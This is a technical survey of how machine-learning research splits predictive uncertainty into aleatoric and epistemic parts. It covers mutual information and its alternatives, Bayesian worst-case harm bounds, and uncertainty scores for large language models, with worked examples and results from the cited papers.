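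These results count against the approximations more than against the formula. For an exact Bayesian learner with a sound prior, expected entropy does not tend to rise or fall as data arrive, because the average of its possible future posteriors is its current posterior. A steady fall means that the networks at first predicted more label noise than the photographs contain. But using the formula with a neural network requires an approximation, and these two attributed uncertainty about the same shapes to opposite causes.

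### Many quantities, two names

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, trace much of the confusion to vocabulary. They count three quantities that researchers call epistemic uncertainty:

- the drop in predictive entropy that unlimited further data would bring,
- the mutual information, and
- the entropy of the model's parameters.

"Aleatoric uncertainty" has four meanings, which can all differ: the predictive entropy left after unlimited data, the expected entropy, the randomness in the training data, and the randomness in the test data. Parameters can remain uncertain even when the predictions are not, and a model with false assumptions can converge to a prediction that doesn't match the real randomness.

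The first quantity on the list comes closest to what people mean by reducible uncertainty. For the coin of unknown bias, it depends on the coin's actual bias. Predictive entropy will eventually drop by 0.693 nats if the coin always lands heads and by nothing if it is fair. The average drop over all the biases the learner considers possible is 0.193 nats, which is the mutual information.

Bickford Smith and colleagues prove that if unlimited data would single out one setting of the parameters, mutual information is the learner's best estimate of how much its predictive uncertainty would fall given that data. "Best" here means having the lowest expected squared error under the learner's own beliefs, which may be far from the truth, especially when data are scarce.

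To see how far off the estimate can be, they used two models simple enough for exact inference, one for tosses of a fair coin and one for draws from a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance. They compared mutual information with the true long-run drop after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 observations, averaged over 50 runs. Mutual information could be a poor estimate with few observations, but it improved with more. It was closer to the information that the next observation would actually give about the parameters, averaged over outcomes at their true frequencies.

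The two comparisons can differ even in a simple case. Suppose a learner with a uniform prior tosses a fair coin once and gets heads. It now gives heads a probability of 2/3, and the mutual information is 0.137 nats. The next toss will reduce the entropy of its posterior over the bias by 0.085 nats on average, so the mutual information overestimates this reduction by 0.05 nats. In the long run, predictive entropy will rise by 0.057 nats, because the learner currently favours heads and will end up at 1/2. As an estimate of a long-run drop, the mutual information is therefore 0.19 nats too high and has the wrong sign.

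This may explain why BALD works. In the active-learning experiments that Bickford Smith and colleagues examined, predictive entropy tended to estimate the long-run drop better than mutual information did, yet choosing labels by mutual information produced more accurate models. They suggest that the choice of the next few labels should depend on what the model will learn from those labels rather than from unlimited data, though they don't claim that this holds in every setting. A score can also be closer to the long-run drop on average and still rank inputs badly, as predictive entropy does when it puts blurred photographs first.

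They propose starting from a decision and its possible losses instead of from two kinds of uncertainty. A learner's uncertainty is then the loss it expects from its best action. If it must estimate a tank's weight under squared-error loss, this expected loss is the variance. If it must give probabilities under logarithmic loss, it is the entropy. The reducible part is the expected drop in this loss after m more observations from a stated source. BALD and expected predictive information gain both approximate such a drop, for different targets. Since nobody has unlimited data, they advise choosing a realistic m and not relying on the split into reducible and irreducible parts.

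They also warn against treating a model's uncertainty as a measure of its accuracy. The average logarithmic loss of a prediction is exactly the sum of the entropy of the real label distribution and the prediction's divergence from that distribution. If "Soviet" is really the label 90% of the time and the model predicts 0.5, its average loss is 0.693, of which 0.325 is randomness and 0.368 is the model's error. Two hypotheses that predict 0.9 and 0.1 give the same figures, but their mutual information can be computed from the model alone, while measuring the model's error requires real labels.

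### Data of the old kind and data of a new kind

The proof that mutual information estimates a long-run drop assumes that the data will eventually single out one hypothesis. The data never do so in the two-hypothesis example, which Young uses to show that two common statements about epistemic uncertainty contradict each other. The first is that it equals the mutual information, and the second is that it is the part of the uncertainty that vanishes with more training data. The mutual information for the sunny American tank stays at 0.693 nats, and the expected entropy at zero, however many ordinary photographs the army adds. All the uncertainty is therefore epistemic under the first statement, but none of it is under the second. The second statement would make it all aleatoric, yet an expected entropy of zero leaves no aleatoric uncertainty.

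But one labelled photograph of an American tank in sunshine would remove all of this uncertainty. Young therefore divides uncertainty into three parts. The aleatoric part remains even if one knows the right hypothesis. The *sample-reducible* part is the mutual information that unlimited data from the old source would remove. The *mechanism-reducible* part is the mutual information that only data from a different source would remove. The table gives the three parts, in nats, for four predictions.

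| Prediction | Aleatoric | Sample-reducible | Mechanism-reducible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin of unknown bias | 0.5 | 0.193 | 0 |
| Sunny American tank | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Sunny American tank, one label in ten wrong | 0.325 | 0 | 0.368 |

Defenders of the standard claim can reply that "reducible" means reducible in principle, by some source of data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman's phrase "additional information" is broad enough to allow this reading. Young accepts that it removes the contradiction between the two statements. But "epistemic" then no longer implies that more of the same data would help.

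Young answers that researchers still use the narrower meaning in practice, whatever they say when asked. Some, for instance, validate an uncertainty estimate by showing that it shrinks as the training set grows. The exact posterior for the sunny American tank would fail this test, since its mutual information should stay at 0.693. So the theorem rules out a common test and a common piece of advice, but it doesn't refute the careful version of the definition.

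Bickford Smith and colleagues' proposal leads to much the same conclusion, since their reducible part depends on the policy for collecting data. They note that this dependence can vanish in the long run if the model is correct, the updating is exact and the data cover the whole range of inputs, which the army's photographs do not.

Plotting average mutual information against the number of examples can sometimes show whether ordinary data help. Young shows that if the training data can't distinguish the hypotheses, average mutual information never falls as examples are added, so a statistically significant fall indicates that they can. In simulations comparing 2 examples with 24, the test detected a fall in all ten runs where the data could distinguish the hypotheses and in none of the ten where they couldn't. A flat curve is inconclusive, because learning may just be slow. The test also requires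 accurate values of mutual information, and Young's results on ensembles give reason to doubt that these are available outside simulations.

Which uncertainty counts as aleatoric can also depend on the information a model includes. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) uses the example of a die, whose result is random in a model that ignores how it was thrown but predictable to someone who knew its exact motion. Similarly, the labels of blurred photographs may be random given only the pixels but predictable with an added infrared image. On the standard view of quantum mechanics, events such as radioactive decay are an exception, because no richer model could predict them.

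This dependence on the model is also a partial defence of the division. Once someone has fixed the inputs, the hypotheses and the source of future data, the amount of uncertainty that further data could remove is well defined. The division becomes misleading when people treat that amount as a property of the photograph.

Haußmann and colleagues divide epistemic uncertainty by its causes, which are differences between training runs, too few data, a set of hypotheses that lacks the true one, and a change between training and use. More data like the training data mainly helps when the cause is too few data. The entropy formula doesn't capture the absence of the true hypothesis, because an error that all the hypotheses share appears in neither the epistemic nor the aleatoric part.

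### Two estimates that rise and fall together

If expected entropy and mutual information measured separate things, an image could easily score high on one and low on the other. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested this with twelve methods that produce a distribution over predictions, including deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and evidential networks. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two was between 0.78 and 0.99 for every method. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve.

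Some correlation is expected, because ImageNet has fewer training examples of the kinds of image that people find hard to label. Mucsányi and colleagues use a different decomposition to estimate that this scarcity accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45, and they attribute the rest to the formulas.

The correlation could also arise without a fault in the formula. Suppose that, for every image, the posterior samples' predictions have a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Mutual information is then about 0.031 nats for images with an average prediction of 0.5, 0.011 at 0.9 and 0.0012 at 0.99. Expected entropy falls in the same order, so the two scores rank the images identically. We should therefore expect a strong correlation when a method's samples differ by about the same amount in log-odds on every image. The sunny American tank is different because two confident rules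 conflict, so mutual information is high and expected entropy is zero, but ordinary test images may include few such cases. However, Mucsányi and colleagues found that the correlation didn't fall much when they artificially added epistemic uncertainty to the dataset, so the choice of images may not be the main reason for the correlation.

The benchmark also used disagreement among people who had labelled the same image as its measure of aleatoric uncertainty. For nearly all methods, the best score had a rank correlation of 0.37 to 0.46 with this disagreement. To measure epistemic uncertainty, the benchmark tested how well the scores detected artificially corrupted images. The scores that the entropy formula recommends for this were often not the best.

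Mucsányi and colleagues found one pair of scores with a correlation of only 0.15: the uncertainty of an ordinary network and the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. They see such pairs as a promising way to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. However, the Mahalanobis score measures novelty, not disagreement between hypotheses. It was also the only method trained to detect these corruptions at the same severity, and its advantage vanished at the next severity level.

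Later tests also found the two estimates hard to separate. According to Christensen and colleagues, Kahl and colleagues (2024) studied networks that label every part of an image and found that separation in simulated data didn't consistently carry over to real data. Scores meant to be epistemic could also reflect disagreement among annotators. When Christensen and colleagues used both scores to detect held-out classes, adding networks to the ensemble improved detection with each score but had no clear effect on how entangled the scores were.

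Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can be separated when their estimates come from different sources. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) uses *concept bottleneck models*, which first predict concepts that people understand, such as whether a restaurant review praises the food, and then derive their answer from those concepts. The epistemic score is the variance between five small prediction heads on one shared language model. The aleatoric score comes from a separate output trained on how much human annotators disagreed.

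On a set of restaurant reviews, the aleatoric score correlated at 0.785 with the share of annotators who couldn't determine a concept, compared with 0.356 for the best existing method. The epistemic score correlated at 0.287 with the model's errors, compared with 0.189 for a similar ensemble. The model was right about 57% of the reviews with high epistemic and low aleatoric scores, and about 86% of those with low epistemic and high aleatoric scores. An engineer therefore has reason to collect more training data for the first group and ask for human judgement on the second. The aleatoric result was much weaker for comments labelled by emotion, where the correlation with annotators' disagreement was 0.198 at best.

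Mukherjee and colleagues also report that correcting the five concepts with the highest aleatoric scores raised accuracy on the restaurant reviews by 18.7 points, while correcting the five with the highest epistemic scores raised it by 6.4. But the dataset has only four concepts, so it is unclear how the two selections could have differed.

The useful separation came from the model's design, not from splitting entropy. Removing the separate aleatoric output reduced the correlation with annotators' disagreement from 0.785 to 0.356. Keeping that output but training it to estimate noise without using the annotators' disagreement gave a correlation of 0.523.

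## Measures proposed in place of mutual information

Most replacements for mutual information keep the posterior samples and change only the formula that combines their predictions. If every sample gives the photo of the American tank in sunshine the same probability of being Soviet, all the formulas give zero. When the samples disagree, the formulas differ in how much weight they give each kind of disagreement.

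### Comparing hypotheses with one another

Mutual information is the average divergence of the hypotheses' predictions from their mean. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, object that this treats the mean as if it were the true prediction. In the two-hypothesis example the mean is 0.5, which neither hypothesis predicts. They therefore compare each hypothesis θ with a second one, θ′, drawn independently from the same posterior:

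K = E_θ E_θ′[KL(p(y | x, θ) ‖ p(y | x, θ′))]

The *expected pairwise divergence*, K, is the average divergence over all pairs of predictions. For two equally likely predictions of 0.9 and 0.1, half of all pairs disagree, and each of these has a divergence of 1.76 nats, so K is 0.879 nats, while the mutual information is 0.368 nats.

In *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) prove that K is about twice the mutual information when the predictions are close together, so the two scores then rank inputs almost identically. The scores diverge when the hypotheses are confident and far apart. K is infinite for the sunny American tank, where each rule assigns probability 1 to its own answer. In *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification*, Sale, Bengs and colleagues (2023) criticize the measure for having no natural upper limit.

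K has no upper limit, so a very confident dissenting sample raises it more than it raises mutual information, which helps in detecting ambiguity. Suppose one sample in a thousand gives "Soviet" a probability of one in a million, and the rest give "American" that probability. The mutual information is 0.0079 nats and K is 0.028. But K keeps growing as the predictions become more extreme, so a single overconfident network can dominate the score.

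K can't be interpreted as the information a label would provide, because K can be infinite, while one label can provide at most 0.693 nats about which of two hypotheses is right. The objection to using the mean also doesn't apply when mutual information is derived as the expected drop in uncertainty about the parameters, since that derivation doesn't require any hypothesis to predict the mean.

### Variance and distance

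Mutual information is a single number for all classes, but some mistakes cost more than others. A doctor may care mostly about the one subtype of a disease that needs an expensive treatment. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, therefore measure uncertainty class by class. If pₖ is a hypothesis's probability for class k and p̄ₖ is the average over hypotheses, the variance version is

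p̄ₖ(1 − p̄ₖ) = E[pₖ(1 − pₖ)] + Var(pₖ)

The terms are the total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty about that class. For predictions of 0.9 and 0.1, they are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.16. The epistemic terms for the two classes sum to 0.32.

Variance doesn't change when the whole distribution of predictions shifts, so it also meets one of Wimmer and colleagues' requirements that mutual information fails. Alamri and colleagues attribute this to the scale each measure uses. Mutual information in effect compares log-odds, so it gives a given difference in probability more weight near 0 and 1, while variance weights it the same everywhere, which is a drawback if rare labels matter. Sale and colleagues found the class-wise measures competitive in experiments on declining uncertain predictions and detecting unfamiliar inputs.

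The 2023 paper by Sale and colleagues uses distance instead. It asks how far the learner's distribution over predictions would have to move to put all its weight on a single prediction q:

epistemic uncertainty = min over q of E[½ Σ |pₖ − qₖ|]

With two classes, this is the average distance of the predictions from their median. It is 0.4 for predictions of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.5, the highest possible value, for the sunny American tank. Wimmer and colleagues wanted the maximum at the uniform distribution, whereas the distance paper puts it at an even split between hypotheses that each assign probability 1 to a different label.

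However, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty no longer sum to total uncertainty. If half the hypotheses predict 0.6 and half predict 1, the paper's formulas give 0.2 for all three. The paper supports the measure with proofs but no experiments.

### Starting from a loss

Kotelevskii and Panov (2024), in *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification via Risk Decompositions for Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, derive many of these measures from one recipe. Choose a loss L for probability predictions, and let H_L(p) be the lowest average loss that any prediction can achieve when the labels occur with probabilities p. Then

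epistemic uncertainty = H_L(p̄) − E[H_L(p_θ)]

where p_θ is the prediction of hypothesis θ. With logarithmic loss, H_L is the entropy and the result is mutual information. Squared error gives the variance summed over classes. Zero-one loss, which charges 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, gives the expected drop in the error rate from learning which hypothesis is right. That version ignores any disagreement that doesn't change the most probable label, so it is zero for hypotheses that predict 0.6 and 1. The recipe also has a pairwise form, which yields K for logarithmic loss.

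The table compares the measures when the samples split evenly and when only one in a thousand differs from the rest. The rows use different units, so values can be compared only within a row.

| Measure | Half give 0.9, half 0.1 | Half give 1, half 0 | One in a thousand gives 0.1, the rest 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.368 | 0.693 | 0.0018 |
| Expected pairwise divergence | 0.879 | infinite | 0.0035 |
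| Variance, summed over classes | 0.32 | 0.5 | 0.0013 |
| Distance | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.0008 |
| Zero-one loss | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.0008 |

None of the replacements removes the dependence on posterior weight. Between the first and last columns, mutual information falls by a factor of about 200, and the replacements fall by factors of 250 to 500.

Alamri and colleagues use losses to relate these measures to the truth. They draw a label from the model's own prediction and compute the loss that the true probabilities p* would incur on it. For logarithmic loss, the average is

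KL(p̄ ‖ p*) + mutual information + expected entropy

Suppose the true probability of "Soviet" is 0.1. If the samples split evenly between 0.9 and 0.1, the three terms are 0.511, 0.368 and 0.325 nats. If all the samples give 0.9, the terms are 1.758, 0 and 0.325 nats. The shared error appears only in the first term, and computing that term requires knowing p*. Other losses have the same three-part decomposition, so changing the loss can't reveal an error that all the samples share.

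They conclude that the measures are consequences of different losses rather than rival definitions, and that the argument over axioms is really about which loss to use. This helps when someone knows the loss. But the three losses above treat the classes symmetrically, and firing on an American tank is far worse than sparing a Soviet one, so someone making that decision would need a different loss.

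### Tests on shared samples

*On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024) compared the formulas fairly by applying them all to the same samples, using ensembles of ten networks on four image datasets. In one test, the ensemble classified images with its averaged prediction and declined up to half of them, the most uncertain first. The choice of formula made little difference to its average accuracy, which was 90.2% with predictive entropy, 90.1% with mutual information and 89.8% with pairwise divergence, against a baseline of 83.0%.

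It mattered somewhat more which model made the prediction. When a single network from the ensemble classified the images, its average divergence from the other members was the best score for finding its mistakes. Mutual information doesn't single out any member, so it can't show that the network in use is the one that disagrees with the rest.

The formulas also differed in how well they detected unfamiliar images. Total uncertainty generally did best across 16 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets, and a measure of disagreement came first only once. In Christensen and colleagues' 2026 experiments, expected entropy likewise often did better than mutual information. On moderately corrupted CIFAR-10 images, however, the disagreement measures did better than the others.

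Kotelevskii and Panov found a similar pattern with ensembles of 20 networks trained on CIFAR-100. Disagreement measures detected blurred versions of the photographs with an average AUROC of 0.776, compared with 0.714 for aleatoric measures. Aleatoric measures were better at detecting house numbers, with an average of 0.849 compared with 0.740. Kotelevskii and Panov suggest that a house number has no meaningful true probabilities over the CIFAR-100 classes, so there is nothing sensible for the posterior to approximate. Blurred photographs are the more relevant test for ambiguity because they still have a correct label that hypotheses can disagree about, although they were not designed to fit two rival rules.

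In the active-learning tests by Schweighofer and colleagues, mutual information was the best of the disagreement measures on MNIST. Pairwise divergence was one of the two worst, as expected of a score that doesn't measure the information gained from a label. But predictive entropy did as well as mutual information, and random choice beat every score until the training set held about 100 images. On Fashion-MNIST, expected entropy, which ignores disagreement, beat all the disagreement measures. There was probably little label noise to avoid, as in the earlier MNIST experiments with BALD. The researchers also used only five networks per round, too few to estimate disagreement well.

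Schweighofer and colleagues (2023) applied mutual information and pairwise divergence to four kinds of posterior sample for networks trained on ImageNet, so the effect of changing the formula can be compared with the effect of changing the samples. The table gives the AUROC for detecting photographs from ImageNet-O, which shows objects from outside the training classes, and from ImageNet-A, which contains natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong.

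| Posterior samples | ImageNet-O, mutual information | ImageNet-O, pairwise | ImageNet-A, mutual information | ImageNet-A, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic-gradient sampler | 0.675 | 0.689 | 0.785 | 0.792 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.682 | 0.720 | 0.829 | 0.860 |
| Ensemble of last layers only | 0.561 | 0.605 | 0.694 | 0.813 |
| Ensemble of whole networks | 0.717 | 0.718 | 0.890 | 0.880 |

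Switching from mutual information to pairwise divergence on the same samples usually helped, by up to 0.119, but with whole networks it made almost no difference on one set and did slightly worse on the other. The choice of formula mattered most where the samples were poorest. Keeping mutual information but switching from last layers to whole networks added 0.156 and 0.196. Part of that gain may come from accuracy, because the whole-network ensemble combined different pretrained models.

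The two choices can also interact. Kotelevskii and Panov trained ensembles with several losses and found that a measure derived from a loss other than the training loss sometimes did badly. Changing the training loss changes the networks, so this result depends on both the networks and the formula.

### Sets of predictions without weights

A *credal set* contains every prediction that the learner considers plausible, without weighting them. With two classes, it is an interval of probabilities. One can build it from posterior samples by taking the lowest and highest probabilities of "Soviet" among them. The simplest measure of epistemic uncertainty is then the interval's width. If some samples are 0.9 and the rest are 0.1, the width is 0.8, whether the samples at 0.1 make up half of the total or one in a thousand. For the sunny American tank, the width is 1.

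Width, like variance, doesn't depend on location, but the difference between the highest and lowest entropy in the set, an alternative measure, does. This difference is 0.082 nats for an interval from 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.270 nats for one of the same width from 0.45 to 0.85.

With three or more classes, the set becomes a region, and its area or volume can replace the width. But the area or volume can be zero even when hypotheses conflict. For example, if two hypotheses disagree about "Soviet" and "American" but agree that the picture doesn't show an empty field, the region between their predictions is a line, which has no area however long it is. Measuring the width for each class separately avoids this problem.

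Without weights, a credal set also can't represent gradual learning. A learner with a uniform prior over a coin's bias never rules out any bias strictly between 0 and 1. After a thousand tosses split evenly between heads and tails, the interval of possible biases still runs from 0 to 1, unless someone sets a cutoff below which a hypothesis no longer counts as plausible.

### The worst case over plausible hypotheses

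Suppose a program must estimate the probability that firing would hit an American tank. The shape rule is correct but has a posterior weight of one in a thousand. It gives "American" a probability of 0.9 for the tank in sunshine, while the brightness rule gives 0.1. The weighted average is 0.1008, almost the same as the brightness rule's estimate alone. A worst-case estimate uses the highest probability from any plausible hypothesis, here 0.9.

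Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, prove a guarantee for such a rule. It works as follows:

1. Rank the hypotheses by posterior probability.
2. Keep a hypothesis if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it.
3. For a proposed action, compute the probability of harm under each hypothesis that remains, and take the highest.

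If the true hypothesis had a prior probability of at least α/δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ, this highest value is never below the true probability of harm, however long the learner runs.

The proof uses the fact that, when the true hypothesis generates the data, the reciprocal of its posterior probability doesn't rise on average as data arrive. The chance that the posterior ever falls to δ times the prior is therefore at most δ. With a prior of 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the true hypothesis's posterior stays above 0.00005 with 95% confidence, so setting α to 0.00005 keeps it in the set. The examples needn't be independent or resemble the next input, so the guarantee covers a first encounter with an American tank in sunshine.

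The assumptions are demanding. The learner's set of hypotheses must include the true one, and the learner must know a lower bound on the true hypothesis's prior probability and compute the posterior exactly. Each hypothesis must also include a probability of harm, so someone has to define harm beforehand.

The guarantee can also lead to too much caution. With α at 0.00005, up to 20,000 hypotheses can remain, and any one of them can block an action. One such hypothesis might be that shape has determined the label so far but every tank from tomorrow onwards will be American. It fits all past photographs, so they can't lower its posterior weight relative to that of the shape rule. If its posterior weight is 0.0001, it adds at most 0.0001 to the averaged probability of harm, but under the worst-case rule it forbids firing on any tank from tomorrow. Bengio and colleagues list controlling this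 overcaution as an open problem.

They also analyse a less cautious rule for independent examples from one fixed source. It picks the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior probability and probability of harm, and uses that hypothesis's probability of harm as its estimate. In the tank example, the product is 0.0999 for brightness and 0.0009 for shape, so the rule picks brightness and estimates the probability of harm as 0.1. The rule's guarantee holds only once the data have made the true hypothesis dominant, so it doesn't apply here, because the army's photographs never do this.

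Even the more cautious rule fails if it takes its maximum over a few random samples, because those samples will rarely include the shape rule. A program can benefit from a worst-case rule only if it searches for hypotheses that disagree. For example, it can train a network to fit all the photographs while giving "American" as high a probability as possible for the new photograph.

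## Measuring ambiguity in large language models

A developer can get posterior samples for an image classifier by training ten more networks. Large language models, which generate text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, cost far too much to train repeatedly. Researchers usually have only one trained model, and the estimate of mutual information from a single posterior sample is always zero.

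The answers are also free text, so two strings can differ but mean the same thing. *Semantic entropy* is a common way to deal with this:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, letting it choose its words at random according to their probabilities.
2. Group the answers that have the same meaning, for example with a second language model.
3. Treat each group's share of the answers as a probability and compute the entropy.

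If the model answers "Paris" six times and "The capital is Paris" four times, the entropy is 0.673 nats over strings but 0 over meanings.

If a model's ten answers split evenly between two meanings, their semantic entropy is 0.693 nats. The answers may differ because the question has several acceptable answers, as when someone asks for the name of one princess in *Frozen*. The request may also be unclear, like "Who is the president of this country?", or the model may lack the knowledge and be guessing. The entropy is the same in all three cases, even though an unclear request calls for a question to the user, missing knowledge calls for a search or more training, and a question with several acceptable answers calls for neither.

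Papers on language models often call a question "ambiguous" if its wording is unclear or it has several right answers. The question about the sunny American tank is clear and has one right answer, but the training data don't determine that answer, so this is a case of missing knowledge.

### Posterior samples from small adapters

A developer can get several models by varying only a few weights. *Low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, freezes a trained weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin matrices have a width of 8, the pair, called an adapter, has 65,536 weights, compared with 16.8 million in W. A developer can train several adapters from different random starts and use them as an ensemble, or train one and fit a Laplace approximation to its weights. The usual formula for mutual information applies in both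 cases.

All these samples share the original model, so they can disagree only about what the additional training did not determine. Last-layer ensembles of image classifiers have the same limitation.

### One model and its gradient

Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, avoid extra training altogether. They ask how much the probability of an answer would change if the weights changed slightly. For small changes,

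Var(p) ≈ gᵀ Σ g

where g is the gradient of the probability with respect to the weights and Σ is the posterior covariance of the weights. A Laplace approximation would estimate Σ from the training data, which outsiders rarely have. Estimating it from other text makes the model look too certain about whatever topics that text covers. Grünefeld and colleagues instead assume that all weights vary equally and independently, so the score is proportional to the squared length of g:

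1. Let the model write its answer.
2. Average the probabilities it gave to the answer's tokens.
3. Compute the gradient of this average in one backward pass and take its squared length.

For the tank network's output, the gradient is the input. It is (1, −1) for the sunny American tank and (1, 1) for a Soviet tank from the training set, and both have a squared length of 2. But after a thousand photographs, the exact variance is 2 for the American tank and 0.001 for the Soviet one. The method misses this difference because the covariance it assumes doesn't depend on the training data.

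Grünefeld and colleagues argue that the assumption holds better in larger networks, because the data leave most directions in a large network's weight space nearly unconstrained. On small classification problems, their score's rank correlation with the variance from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo ranged from 0.44 to 0.99. As they enlarged one network, the correlation first fell, then recovered to 0.87 at about a million weights.

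They then used several scores to separate four language models' right answers from their wrong ones. TriviaQA tests factual recall, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. The table gives the average AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5. The output variance is p(1 − p), where p is the average from step 2.

| Score | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own estimate that its answer is right | 0.69 | 0.55 |
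| Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Output variance | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Squared gradient | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Output variance and squared gradient | 0.61 | 0.63 |

Grünefeld and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about the weights helps most when plausible answers conflict, as on TruthfulQA. Their evidence is modest, since the gradient alone scored 0.55 there and combining it with the output variance raised the score by only 0.03. The method was 46 to 107 times as fast as the alternatives, but they say its results varied too much between models to rely on it for individual answers.

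### Repeating an earlier answer

A method proposed by Yadkori and colleagues in 2024 tests whether a model's answers influence one another:

1. Ask the question and record the answer.
2. Ask again, with that answer included in the prompt as one possible answer.
3. Measure how strongly the second answer depends on the first.

Suggesting an answer in the prompt should not change how often a model names each princess in *Frozen* if it has learned both names, but an uncertain model may treat the suggestion as evidence. In an exact Bayesian learner, the first label affects the prediction of the second only through the parameters, so the mutual information between two labels can't exceed the mutual information between one label and the parameters. Both quantities are zero for the fair coin. They are 0.057 and 0.193 nats for the coin of unknown bias, and both are 0.693 nats for the sunny American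 tank.

This reasoning resembles the paired-label method of Johnson and colleagues, but they trained their network on real pairs of labels. An ordinary language model isn't trained to treat an answer in its prompt as a second expert's opinion. It may copy that answer even when it could give a better one, or ignore it when it couldn't.

### Questions with several right answers

In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) tested whether such scores still work when a question has more than one right answer. They measured the model's real error as KL(p* ‖ p), where p* is the true distribution over answers and p is the model's.

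If only one answer is right, the error is −ln p(right answer), and entropy must correlate fairly well with it. A model that splits its probability evenly between two answers has an error of at least 0.693 nats. A confident model's error is either very small or large, and large errors must be rare if its average loss is low.

This link no longer holds when a question has several right answers. Suppose the true distribution for the *Frozen* question is 67% Elsa and 33% Anna. A model that names them equally often has the highest possible entropy for two answers, but its error is only 0.06 nats. A model that names Elsa 99% of the time has an entropy of 0.056 nats and an error of 0.89 nats. More generally, no score computed from p alone can determine the error. For the same p, the error is zero if p* equals p, but at least ln K if the only right answer is the one to which the model gives the lowest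 probability of K answers.

To test this, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with a known p*, so they took questions from two existing datasets and estimated p* from how often each answer appears in Wikipedia. Elsa got 67% because they counted 188 instances of support for her and 91 for Anna. The resulting datasets, MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*, have 468 and 2,553 questions.

The table shows how often each score correctly ranked two questions by the model's error, where guessing would give 0.5. The ranges cover six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Mutual information comes from an ensemble of three different language models. The "probe" is a small network trained to predict the error from the language model's internal activations.

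| Score | TriviaQA, one right answer | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Repeated prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Probe | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Mutual information | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Tomov and colleagues describe the scores as near random when questions have several right answers. That description fits the results on MAQA\* better than those on AmbigQA\*. When the true distribution was very spread out, many scores ranked questions in the wrong order.

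Part of this may come from how error is defined. A model that always names Elsa is always correct, but its measured error is high because it doesn't reproduce Wikipedia's proportions. Its entropy is low, so enough cases like this would reverse the ranking. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that models approach these proportions with unlimited data, although estimates from other text collections gave similar proportions.

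Tomov and colleagues point out that if each member of an ensemble is certain of a different answer and all those answers are equally likely to be right, the average prediction is perfect while mutual information is at its maximum. This is possible because mutual information measures how much we would learn from a label, not the error of the average prediction. The experiment therefore shows that disagreement among three ready-made models poorly predicts their error, which matters to anyone who uses it as an estimate of error. It doesn't show how well disagreement among samples from a better posterior would reveal missing knowledge.

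### Comparing clarified versions of a request

For unclear requests, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, vary the question instead of the model:

1. Have a language model write several clarifications of the request, such as "This country refers to the US."
2. Add each clarification to the request and sample answers to each version.
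3. Compute the mutual information from the answer distributions, treating each version as if it were a posterior sample.

Clarifications C take the place of the parameters in the formula:

H[p̄(y)] = I(y; C | x) + E[H[p(y | x, C)]]

Here, however, the mutual information measures disagreement between readings of the request. Hou and colleagues therefore call it aleatoric and treat the remaining entropy as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. If the president question has two equally likely readings and the model is certain of a different answer to each, the mutual information is 0.693 nats and the remaining entropy is zero.

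Clarifications do not change the model's answer distribution for the *Frozen* question, so the mutual information is zero and the remaining entropy is 0.693. This entropy is not epistemic uncertainty, because both names the model gives are correct. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that interpreting it as epistemic assumes unclear wording is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty.

The method was tested with GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, on 200 questions from AmbigQA, some of them unclear. With clarifications written by GPT-4, mutual information detected the unclear questions with an AUROC of 0.717, compared with 0.549 for semantic entropy and 0.536 for an ensemble that varied the worked examples in the prompt. With the dataset's own clarifications, mutual information scored 0.898. The main difficulty was therefore generating the relevant readings, since a missing reading has the same effect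 as a missing hypothesis. On a set of deliberately unclear instructions, where the readings were easier to find, mutual information scored 0.813 with the model's own clarifications.

### When a system can ask

Hou and colleagues call the uncertainty in an unclear request irreducible because no amount of training would remove it. But they also propose showing the user a list of clarifications, and the user's choice would remove the uncertainty in one step.

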